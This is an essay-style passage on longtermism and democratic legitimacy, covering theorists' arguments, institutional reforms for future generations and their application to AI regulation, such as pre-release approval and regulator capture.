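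Schmidt and Barrett give longtermists reasons not to extend Mittiga's argument to anything that protects enormous future value. Few theorists think a state can become legitimate by doing enough good, though many agree that it can lose its legitimacy by acting very badly. A government that declared a perpetual emergency would risk a totalitarian takeover or the lock-in of bad values, which longtermists particularly want to avoid. The extension also fits poorly with Mittiga's own reasoning, which starts from a government's task of keeping its citizens safe. That task doesn't obviously include protecting people a million years from now.

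Allen Buchanan connects legitimacy to justice instead. He argues that states are so powerful and dangerous that only something as weighty as justice could make it right to establish one, so a state is legitimate when it meets minimal standards of justice. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that longtermists could make the same argument about the value at stake in the far future and conclude that a state is legitimate only if it pursues that value appropriately. This condition would not necessarily replace the others. Mittiga notes that Buchanan also thinks each citizen must have an equal say in who holds political power. If longtermists are right that existing institutions badly neglect the far future, hardly any state today would be legitimate under this condition.

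### Do governments rule people who don't exist yet?

The philosopher Tyler John, who wrote his dissertation on the subject (*Chronopolitanism*, 2022), questions the assumption that governments must justify themselves only to the living. Governments need legitimacy because they may coerce, dominate or subordinate the people under them. John argues that whichever relation creates this need, it also holds between governments and future people. Ludvig Beckman replies that governments can't rule future people, because future people can repeal or change our laws. If parliament introduces a tax today, people in 2150 will pay it only if their own parliament has kept it.

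Beckman also distinguishes harming people from ruling them. In *Power and future people's freedom* (2016), he argues that greenhouse gas emissions do not amount to domination of future people, even though climate change harms them. But his argument about repeal weakens the harder a law is to repeal. If changing a constitution takes a 90% majority, 89% of citizens in 2150 could oppose one of its rules and still have to live under it. Longtermists who entrench an institution for the sake of future people therefore come closer to ruling them.

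If John is right, legitimacy may even require longtermist institutions, because future people would need representation. But they can't vote or consent, and it is unclear what could replace their approval. One option is to ask what they would consent to. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, argues against the philosopher Axel Gosseries that someone may sometimes legitimately represent people who never authorized them.

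The boundary problem in democratic theory is the question of who must have a part in a decision. A vote can't settle it, since someone must first decide who can vote. In *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, Gosseries assumes that people subject to legal rules should have a prior say about them. This is a version of the all-subjected principle, which includes everyone whom a decision binds or coerces. The all-affected principle instead includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, or might affect.

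Both principles seem to include future people, but they face difficulties. If Beckman is right about repeal, our decisions don't subject future people to anything. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö denies that we can affect people several generations from now. Schmidt and Barrett connect this to the non-identity problem, which makes it unclear whether our decisions leave any future person better or worse off. Some theorists therefore set both principles aside and first ask why democracy is valuable.

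Anyone who includes future people must also decide how much influence to give them. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, there are 10,000 expected future people for each person alive today. If everyone had one vote, people alive today would have about a ten-thousandth of the votes, and living trustees would have to cast the rest.

### Do democracies serve the long run?

People value democracy partly for its own sake, because it gives everyone an equal say, and partly for its results. In *High Stakes Instrumentalism*, Halstead (2016) argues that almost all democratic theorists put results first when enough is at stake, and accept that we should use an undemocratic procedure, such as judicial review, if nothing else would prevent a severe injustice. He thinks this matters far more often than they suppose, because democracies commit severe injustices in most areas of policy. His examples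 include factory farming, climate policy and long prison sentences for drug offences, and he names the neglect of existential risks as another obvious candidate.

Even together with the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument, Halstead's principle does not clearly make results decisive whenever the far future is at stake. The principle covers procedures that would actually produce a severe injustice, whereas longtermists are often concerned with a small chance of disaster. It is also unclear whether failing to bring future people into existence does anyone an injustice. Halstead himself says he is unsure whether undemocratic procedures would do better. To find out, we have to compare how different governments perform.

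Schmidt and Barrett cite research associating democracy with economic growth, better health and education, and fewer wars, particularly between democracies. They concede that elections make politicians focus on the next few years. They know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which Roman Krznaric discusses in *The Good Ancestor*. The index correlates strongly with democracy. Philosophy News similarly reports that democracies do better than autocracies at preserving forests, keeping public finances sustainable and educating young children.

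The correlation doesn't show that democracy is the cause. Schmidt and Barrett observe that most rich countries, apart from tax havens and petrostates, are broadly liberal democracies, so wealth may explain part of the correlation. Good nurseries and forests are also weak evidence of whether a government would prepare for a disaster that may not happen for centuries. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, adds that democracies vary widely in their climate policies, and that fossil-fuel interests can capture both democracies and autocracies.

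Schmidt and Barrett say that authoritarian governments have poor environmental records and cite Mittiga in support, but his paper is more mixed. He mentions some evidence that more deliberative democracies perform better. He also writes that nearly all wealthy democracies have failed to respond adequately to climate change, while several poorer authoritarian regimes have adopted stringent policies.

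Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, use Rawls's theory to question whether justice requires democracy. Rawls asks what principles people would choose in an "original position", in which they don't know their own place in society. He thinks they would insist on equal political liberty, including one vote each. Porter and Gibbons point out that people in this position must also choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed, so they would worry a great deal about existential risk. They would know that voters have little reason to become informed or think carefully about politics, since one vote changes almost nothing, and that politicians seeking re-election neglect the long term. Most existential risks are remote, unlikely and technically complex, so these failings could be especially harmful.

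Porter and Gibbons conclude that people in the original position have some reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to reject democracy as a requirement of justice and instead permit experiments with at least some non-democratic systems. They compare these people to a man betting in a hurry on several horse races who sees a colt hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses may be in even worse condition, but he has some reason to doubt that the colt will win every race.

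They also doubt that democratic institutions explain why democracies outperform today's autocracies, and suggest that some untried system might do better than either. That is possible, but a bad experiment in government may be much harder to end than a bad bet. Porter and Gibbons count inescapable, universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, so people in the original position would have to consider whether the experiment could cause one.

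### Experts or the public?

How much voters' ignorance matters depends on whether they are right more often than not. The Condorcet Jury Theorem applies when voters independently choose between a right and a wrong answer, each with the same probability *p* of being right. With 11 voters, the majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance that exactly *k* are right is C(11, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*), where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from 11. Adding up the chances for six to 11 right voters shows that the majority is right about 75% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% and 2% of the time, respectively.

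If ordinary people are usually wrong about what will help the distant future, a larger electorate is more likely to choose wrongly. That favours epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. But Schmidt and Barrett suggest that the question may be so hard that experts are hardly better at answering it than anyone else. Suppose experts are right 55% of the time and ordinary people 52%. A majority of five experts would be right about 59% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 ordinary people about 90% of the time.

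The public wins this comparison only if ordinary people are still more likely to be right than wrong. The difficulty of a question doesn't guarantee that, and a shared bias towards the near future could push everyone below 50%. That bias would also make their errors less independent, so adding voters would help less than the theorem predicts.

### Gregory and Maheshwari's Substitution Test

Schmidt and Barrett conclude that longtermism seems more likely to reinforce the case for democracy based on its results than to challenge it. Gregory and Maheshwari, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, object that institutions able to achieve longtermist goals would no longer be democratic. They think such institutions need five features:

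- Permanence: voters cannot abolish them, because projects such as pandemic preparedness take decades or centuries.
- Irreversibility: later governments cannot easily overturn their decisions or cut their budgets in a recession.
- Expertise-based authority: specialists decide, because most voters and politicians can't assess existential risks or questions in population ethics.
- Insulation from popular pressure: officials serve long terms, perhaps 20 years, with guaranteed funding.
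- Temporal asymmetry: future people's interests prevail over ours when they conflict, because there may be so many more of them.

The Substitution Test consists in replacing four features of democracy with these longtermist alternatives, then asking whether the result is still a democracy.

| Feature of democracy | What it means | Replacement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodicity | Officials regularly need voters to renew their power | Permanence | A Future Generations Council with very long or lifetime appointments |
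| Reversibility | Later majorities can undo earlier decisions | Irreversibility | A 90% majority to change AI safety rules |
| Contemporaneity | Officials answer to people who live alongside them | Temporal asymmetry and insulation | Boards for future people that can overrule present majorities |
| Openness | Citizens can keep changing their minds about the future they want | A course that experts set and protect from revision | A panel of AI safety experts with binding authority over technology policy |

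Gregory and Maheshwari compare this to replacing the parts of a car. A car with a new engine is still a car, but if you also replace the wheels, transmission, steering and frame, you may be building something else. They accept that democracies already have some fairly permanent institutions, such as the US Supreme Court, but object to extending this permanence to everything longtermists want to protect. Elections could continue, but citizens could no longer hold officials to account or change course. They concede that humanity's survival might justify this loss, but criticize longtermists for wanting to keep democratic legitimacy as well. They think even weak longtermism leads to the five requirements.

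A reader commented on Gregory and Maheshwari's essay that these features may be desirable from a purely longtermist point of view, but that institutional longtermism doesn't require them. A policy that a simple majority can reverse may still do good. Someone who cared only about animals might also want laws that even 90% of voters couldn't change, yet we don't conclude that animal welfare is incompatible with democracy. The reader adds that a state could spend, for example, 10% of its resources on the long term and decide democratically about the rest. Longtermists also have a reason to leave important decisions to later generations, who will probably know more about how to improve the future.

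This reply fits what Schmidt and Barrett propose. Giving long-term effects significant weight doesn't mean that future people's interests must prevail in every conflict. Schmidt and Barrett also leave open whether longtermists should try to change constitutions at all. Because we can predict so little, they suggest making institutions "better at getting better" through experimentation and learning, which is nearly the opposite of making them permanent. Beckman and Uggla's *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?* (2017) defends an even milder institution, an ombudsman with no power to sanction or compel anyone. They think this makes the office more acceptable to parliaments and more consistent with democratic legitimacy. Gregory and Maheshwari would answer that later governments could ignore such an office. That is true, but it might still influence some decisions.

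The objection is harder for full longtermists to answer. If someone adds up the interests of quadrillions of possible people, it is hard to see why eight billion living people should be free to close an institution that slightly reduces the risk of extinction. Schmidt and Barrett can say that democracy and legitimacy matter too. But they don't say how much these values should count against the far future, so they can avoid the conflict more easily than someone with a more precise view could.

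### Ideology and billionaire donors

Schmidt and Barrett also worry that longtermism could become a political ideology that excuses or worsens present wrongs in the name of a long and glorious future. This could happen even if longtermism is true, through deliberate abuse or motivated reasoning. The political theorist Dennis Thompson thinks democracy's attention to the present offers some protection. *A New Politics of Time* quotes his claim that democracy is less vulnerable than other forms of government to zealots and revolutionaries who demand great sacrifices for the future. If he is right, reforms that make democracies less short-sighted might weaken this protection.

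The other worry is that private donors, including billionaires associated with effective altruism, have paid for much of the work on longtermism. Critics call this undemocratic and elitist. Schmidt and Barrett consider the criticism especially pressing after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had a longtermist philanthropic arm. A commenter on *High stakes instrumentalism and billionaire philanthropy*, another forum post, suggests a compromise in which the law reserves a fund for a cause such as global health and leaves decisions about how to spend it to democratic control.

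Schmidt and Barrett add that if the problem is that philanthropists bypass the democratic process, it may affect individual longtermism more than institutional longtermism. A parliament that creates an agency for future generations hasn't been bypassed, though its members may have relied on research and campaigns that a few very rich people paid for.

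## What follows for the design of institutions and the governance of AI?

A legislator who accepts institutional longtermism still has to decide what to change first. In their 2022 paper, Barrett and Schmidt describe two choices. Reformers can target a specific threat, such as an engineered pandemic, or improve conditions more broadly, for example by helping governments make better decisions. They can also act urgently, setting up institutions that could start work soon, or patiently, aiming for good institutions even if these take a very long time to achieve. The two choices can be combined in any way.

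| | Targeted | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Set up a pandemic preparedness agency now | Appoint ombudspeople for future generations, or resist democratic backsliding |
| Patient | Work slowly towards a blueprint of ideal institutions | Encourage experiments, so that institutions keep improving |

Barrett and Schmidt want research on all of these. They think targeted reforms make more sense the more confident we are about what will help. Urgent reforms make more sense the more likely it is that we live at the "hinge of history", a time when people have unusual control over the long-run future.

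### How urgent is it to prevent extinction?

In the revised chapter, Schmidt and Barrett connect urgent reform with the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that the risk of extinction is high now but will later be very low. They give no numbers, but a simple illustration (not theirs) shows how much depends on the hypothesis.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, forever. Humanity can then expect to survive 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 more centuries. If some institution removed all of this century's risk, the expected number would rise to 1 + 4 = 5, a gain of one century. The gain is the same for any constant risk. At 1% a century, for example, the expected number rises from 99 to 100.

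Now suppose the risk is 20% in this century but 0.01% in each later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect another 0.9999 / 0.0001 = 9,999 centuries, or 10,000 including this one. The expected total is 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000 centuries with this century's risk and 10,000 without it, so removing that risk adds 2,000.

Someone who rejects the hypothesis still has reason to act, since an extra century could contain many billions of lives. But they should probably care more about how long an institution lasts. If the risk is 20% in every century, an institution that permanently halves it raises the expected number of centuries from four to nine, which is five times the benefit of removing this century's risk alone.

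### John and MacAskill's four reforms

John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose mostly broad reforms. They blame political short-termism on ignorance about the future, on weak motivation to care about it, and on institutions that reward quick results, and they recommend four remedies:

- Research institutes inside government would report on long-term trends and choose their own topics. One precedent is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995.
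- Futures assemblies of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens would advise the government on behalf of future generations.
- Posterity impact statements would set out the expected long-term effects of a bill. In a stricter version, legislators would also pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage.
- An upper house would represent future generations, and no bill could become law without its agreement. Its members' pensions would depend on how things had turned out some decades later.

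John and MacAskill think governments could adopt the first three now, but call the upper house speculative. They expect weaker bodies to last longer, because politicians have removed stronger ones. According to González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations could delay legislation and lasted one term. Hungary downgraded a commissioner who could suspend administrative orders. But weaker bodies don't always survive. Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although it had no formal powers and 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 study had found its reports useful or very useful.

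### Paying people for results thirty years later

John, in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, combines the citizens' assembly with the delayed pension. His preferred scheme works as follows:

1. A lottery selects 100 to 600 citizens. They serve one term of three to five years, on roughly a legislator's salary.
2. They spend about a year learning from experts and judging the assembly that sat 30 years earlier. They decide how large a bonus its members receive.
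3. They then advise the government. They have researchers, archivists and press staff, but little or no power to compel anyone.
4. Thirty years later, another assembly sets their own bonus. It considers both the policies they promoted and how well they judged their predecessors.

The second part of that judgement extends the time horizon. The 2030 assembly wants to please the 2060 assembly, which wants to please the 2090 assembly, so members in 2030 have a financial reason to think about 2090.

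The incentive can fail if people know which assembly will be the last. Nobody will judge that assembly, so it may set bonuses carelessly. The assembly before it then has no reason to do its job well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier assembly. John suggests choosing final auditors with a known sense of justice, much as we rely on jurors, or running the scheme indefinitely so that nobody knows when it will end.

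In an appendix, the economist Charlotte Siegmann proves that an indefinite chain can hold if γ < 1 − δ. Here γ is the personal benefit a member gets from giving a dollar to her predecessors, and δ is how much less she values a dollar due in 30 years because she is impatient, may die first, or fears that parliament will abolish the scheme. If she discounts by 5% a year in total, that future dollar is worth about 23 cents to her now. Giving a dollar away must then bring her less than 23 cents' worth of satisfaction, or she will be tempted to hand out undeserved bonuses.

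Most people probably meet this condition, but it doesn't rule out corruption. Each assembly could also pay its predecessors in full regardless of what they had done, and expect the same treatment later. John replies that the public would abolish such an assembly. But the scheme is meant for a society that neglects the future, and its voters might sooner abolish an assembly that kept asking them for sacrifices.

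The bonus is also a poor incentive for preventing extinction. If members ignore a 1% risk of extinction, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and their successors see no harm. If extinction does happen, nobody is left to withhold the money. John considers judging members by what they knew at the time. This would help, but their successors would have to recognise a danger that never materialised. He thinks the scheme might make people consider the next hundred to thousand years when they act, but very probably not the next million. It therefore suits medium longtermism much better than full longtermism.

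No government has tried anything like it. González-Ricoy surveys more familiar devices. Some insulate officials from voters, and others bind elected politicians to rules.

| Device | How it would protect future people | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agency or office | Officials who don't face elections decide policy or monitor the government | They may have no more concern for the future than politicians do |
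| Reserved seats in parliament | Environmentalists elect members to speak for future generations | Other citizens have no say over those seats |
| Constitutional clause | Courts can review laws that violate duties to future people | Later majorities find it hard to amend |
| Trust fund or earmarked tax | Revenue goes to a stated long-term purpose | It adapts less easily to new information |
| Retrospective accountability | A later assembly sets the members' bonuses | It depends on expectations about people 30 years away |

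González-Ricoy generally prefers binding rules to independent bodies. He cites survey experiments by Jacobs and Matthews, in which binding rules had an observable effect on support for long-term investments but independent bodies did not, apparently because people couldn't tell what the unelected officials would want. Independent bodies have one advantage when the future is very uncertain, because an agency can change course more easily than a constitution.

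### AI, lock-in and world government

Schmidt and Barrett say very little about AI. It is one of their 13 closing questions, and in two sentences they say that it brings vast opportunities and risks and that political philosophers could contribute to governing it. The other questions concern global governance, citizens' duties when their state neglects the future, other philosophical traditions, animals, new values such as adaptability, which institutions to reform, pandemics, nuclear weapons, population, space settlement, longtermism as an ideology, and private donors. Some of these could affect the case for longtermism. For instance, Schmidt and Barrett ask whether humanity's survival is good on balance, given how humanity treats animals.

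Their other remarks on AI mostly concern lock-in, the fixing of values or of a regime for so long that later people cannot correct it. The economist Bryan Caplan fears that dictators could use AI-driven surveillance and life extension to entrench themselves. Surveillance would make revolts harder to organise, and life extension would prevent struggles over succession. An artificial general intelligence might also become so powerful that the goals it started with persist. Either danger would be a reason for urgency even if the time of perils hypothesis is false, because a tyranny that lasted 500 years would be terrible by a medium longtermist's standards, whatever happened to extinction risk afterwards.

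The risk of totalitarianism also creates a dilemma about global governance. Countries probably need to act together on AI and pandemics, because a disaster that starts in one country can spread to all of them, and a government that restrains its own companies may fear falling behind. But an authority strong enough to make every country comply might become a tyranny, with no foreign rivals to resist it and nowhere for its opponents to flee. Bostrom's global surveillance state is the extreme case of such an authority. Schmidt and Barrett ask whether longtermists should want more centralisation or less, but leave the question open.

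Coordination does not always require a central authority. Governments could agree to admit each other's inspectors, for example, while each kept control of its own police and courts. But any of them could later refuse. The United Nations has mostly considered milder measures than this. Barrett and Schmidt list four proposals that followed its 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*: a Trusteeship Council, a Futures Lab, a Special Envoy and a Declaration on Future Generations. The General Assembly adopted the declaration in September 2024. Because it does not bind governments, it poses no totalitarian risk, but it also can't stop a dangerous project.

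In reply to the agenda, a community organiser in Nigeria argues that such institutions must not belong only to wealthy democracies. Most discussion of AI governance takes place in the United States, Europe and China, though most people live elsewhere. The organiser fears that a minority will enjoy the benefits of AI while the majority bears the risks, and suggests that bodies such as the African Union set up advisory councils on long-term technological risks. The organiser concedes that the places where companies build the most advanced systems matter most if a dangerous system appears suddenly, but thinks a gradual transformation is more likely. Wider participation also bears on the dilemma about central power, since one government cannot as easily dominate an agreement that needs the consent of many.

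Other political philosophers have recently examined AI and power in more detail, though they usually focus on companies rather than dictators. The MINT Lab at Johns Hopkins University, directed by Seth Lazar, has a project on "Post-AGI Political Philosophy". In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue that AI agents controlled by the dominant platforms would deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave, and they would prefer agents that answer to their users. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, proposes a way to measure how unequal power is among those who shape AI. The work most directly relevant to legitimacy is *Using LLMs to Advance Democratic Values* (2026), in which Lazar and Manuali argue that language models should support informal public debate but should not automate formal political decisions. If they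 are right, a government should not ask an AI system to cast votes for future people, even if the system could predict what those people would want.

### A law requiring approval before release

Schmidt and Barrett do not apply their questions to any particular AI law, so the following application is not theirs. In September 2026, Adam Schiff, a US senator from California, called for independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His MONITOR Act would also require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It had not become law by 4 December 2026.

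Present citizens would gain some protection against disasters that could kill them, but lose whatever good a model would have done during the delay. Much of the case for the law can therefore rest on the interests of people already alive, as with Shulman and Thornley's package. It is harder to decide what standard the regulator should apply. The July text of a rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), offers one answer by defining acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

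The result of that comparison depends greatly on which people the regulator counts. Imagine a model that would save 200,000 lives through medical research but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80,000 lives, so the regulator should approve it. If the regulator also counts the 10^14 future people in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, the expected loss is a billion lives. It could then approve the model only if the chance of extinction were below about two in a billion, and nobody can measure a risk that precisely. Schmidt and Barrett's "significant weight" lies somewhere between ignoring future people and counting them all equally, but a regulator would need to know how much weight to give them.

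Americans can consent to the law through Congress, and the law could probably meet a demand for public justification because it protects them too. People in Lagos or Dhaka and future people have no vote in Congress, although an American model could also harm or help them. On the all-affected principle, this counts against letting Congress decide alone, but it counts equally against having no law, because a company's executives would then decide alone. González-Ricoy argues more generally that existing institutions need justifying as much as new ones do. A reasonable compromise might be to share test results with other governments and let them object before a model is released.

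Congress should be able to change the rule for which AI systems must be tested by an ordinary majority. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing for developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power, as reported in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such a threshold goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing, so requiring a 90% majority to change it, as in Gregory and Maheshwari's example, would be a mistake even from a longtermist point of view. Individual approvals under the rule can be harder to reverse than refusals. A regulator that wrongly refuses a model can approve it next year, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies of it. This is a reason to demand more evidence for an approval than for a delay.

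The companies are the most obvious candidates to capture the regulator. Schiff is glad that the biggest ones are asking for regulation, but large firms can also benefit from an approval process that smaller rivals can't afford. Another bipartisan bill would have private organisations, licensed by a centre in the Commerce Department, audit the developers. The penalty would be $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry object to the audits.

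A president could also capture the regulator, which matters more if one worries about totalitarian risk. The Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so a president might approve models from friendly companies, hold back those of critics, or keep the most powerful systems for the government's own use. A framework that Senator Blumenthal posted in 2023 would have put an independent body in charge of licensing, and it considered letting state attorneys general help enforce the rules. That would make it harder for one person to control both licensing and enforcement. It would also insulate the regulator from voters, so Congress would need to keep the power to investigate its decisions and replace its leaders.
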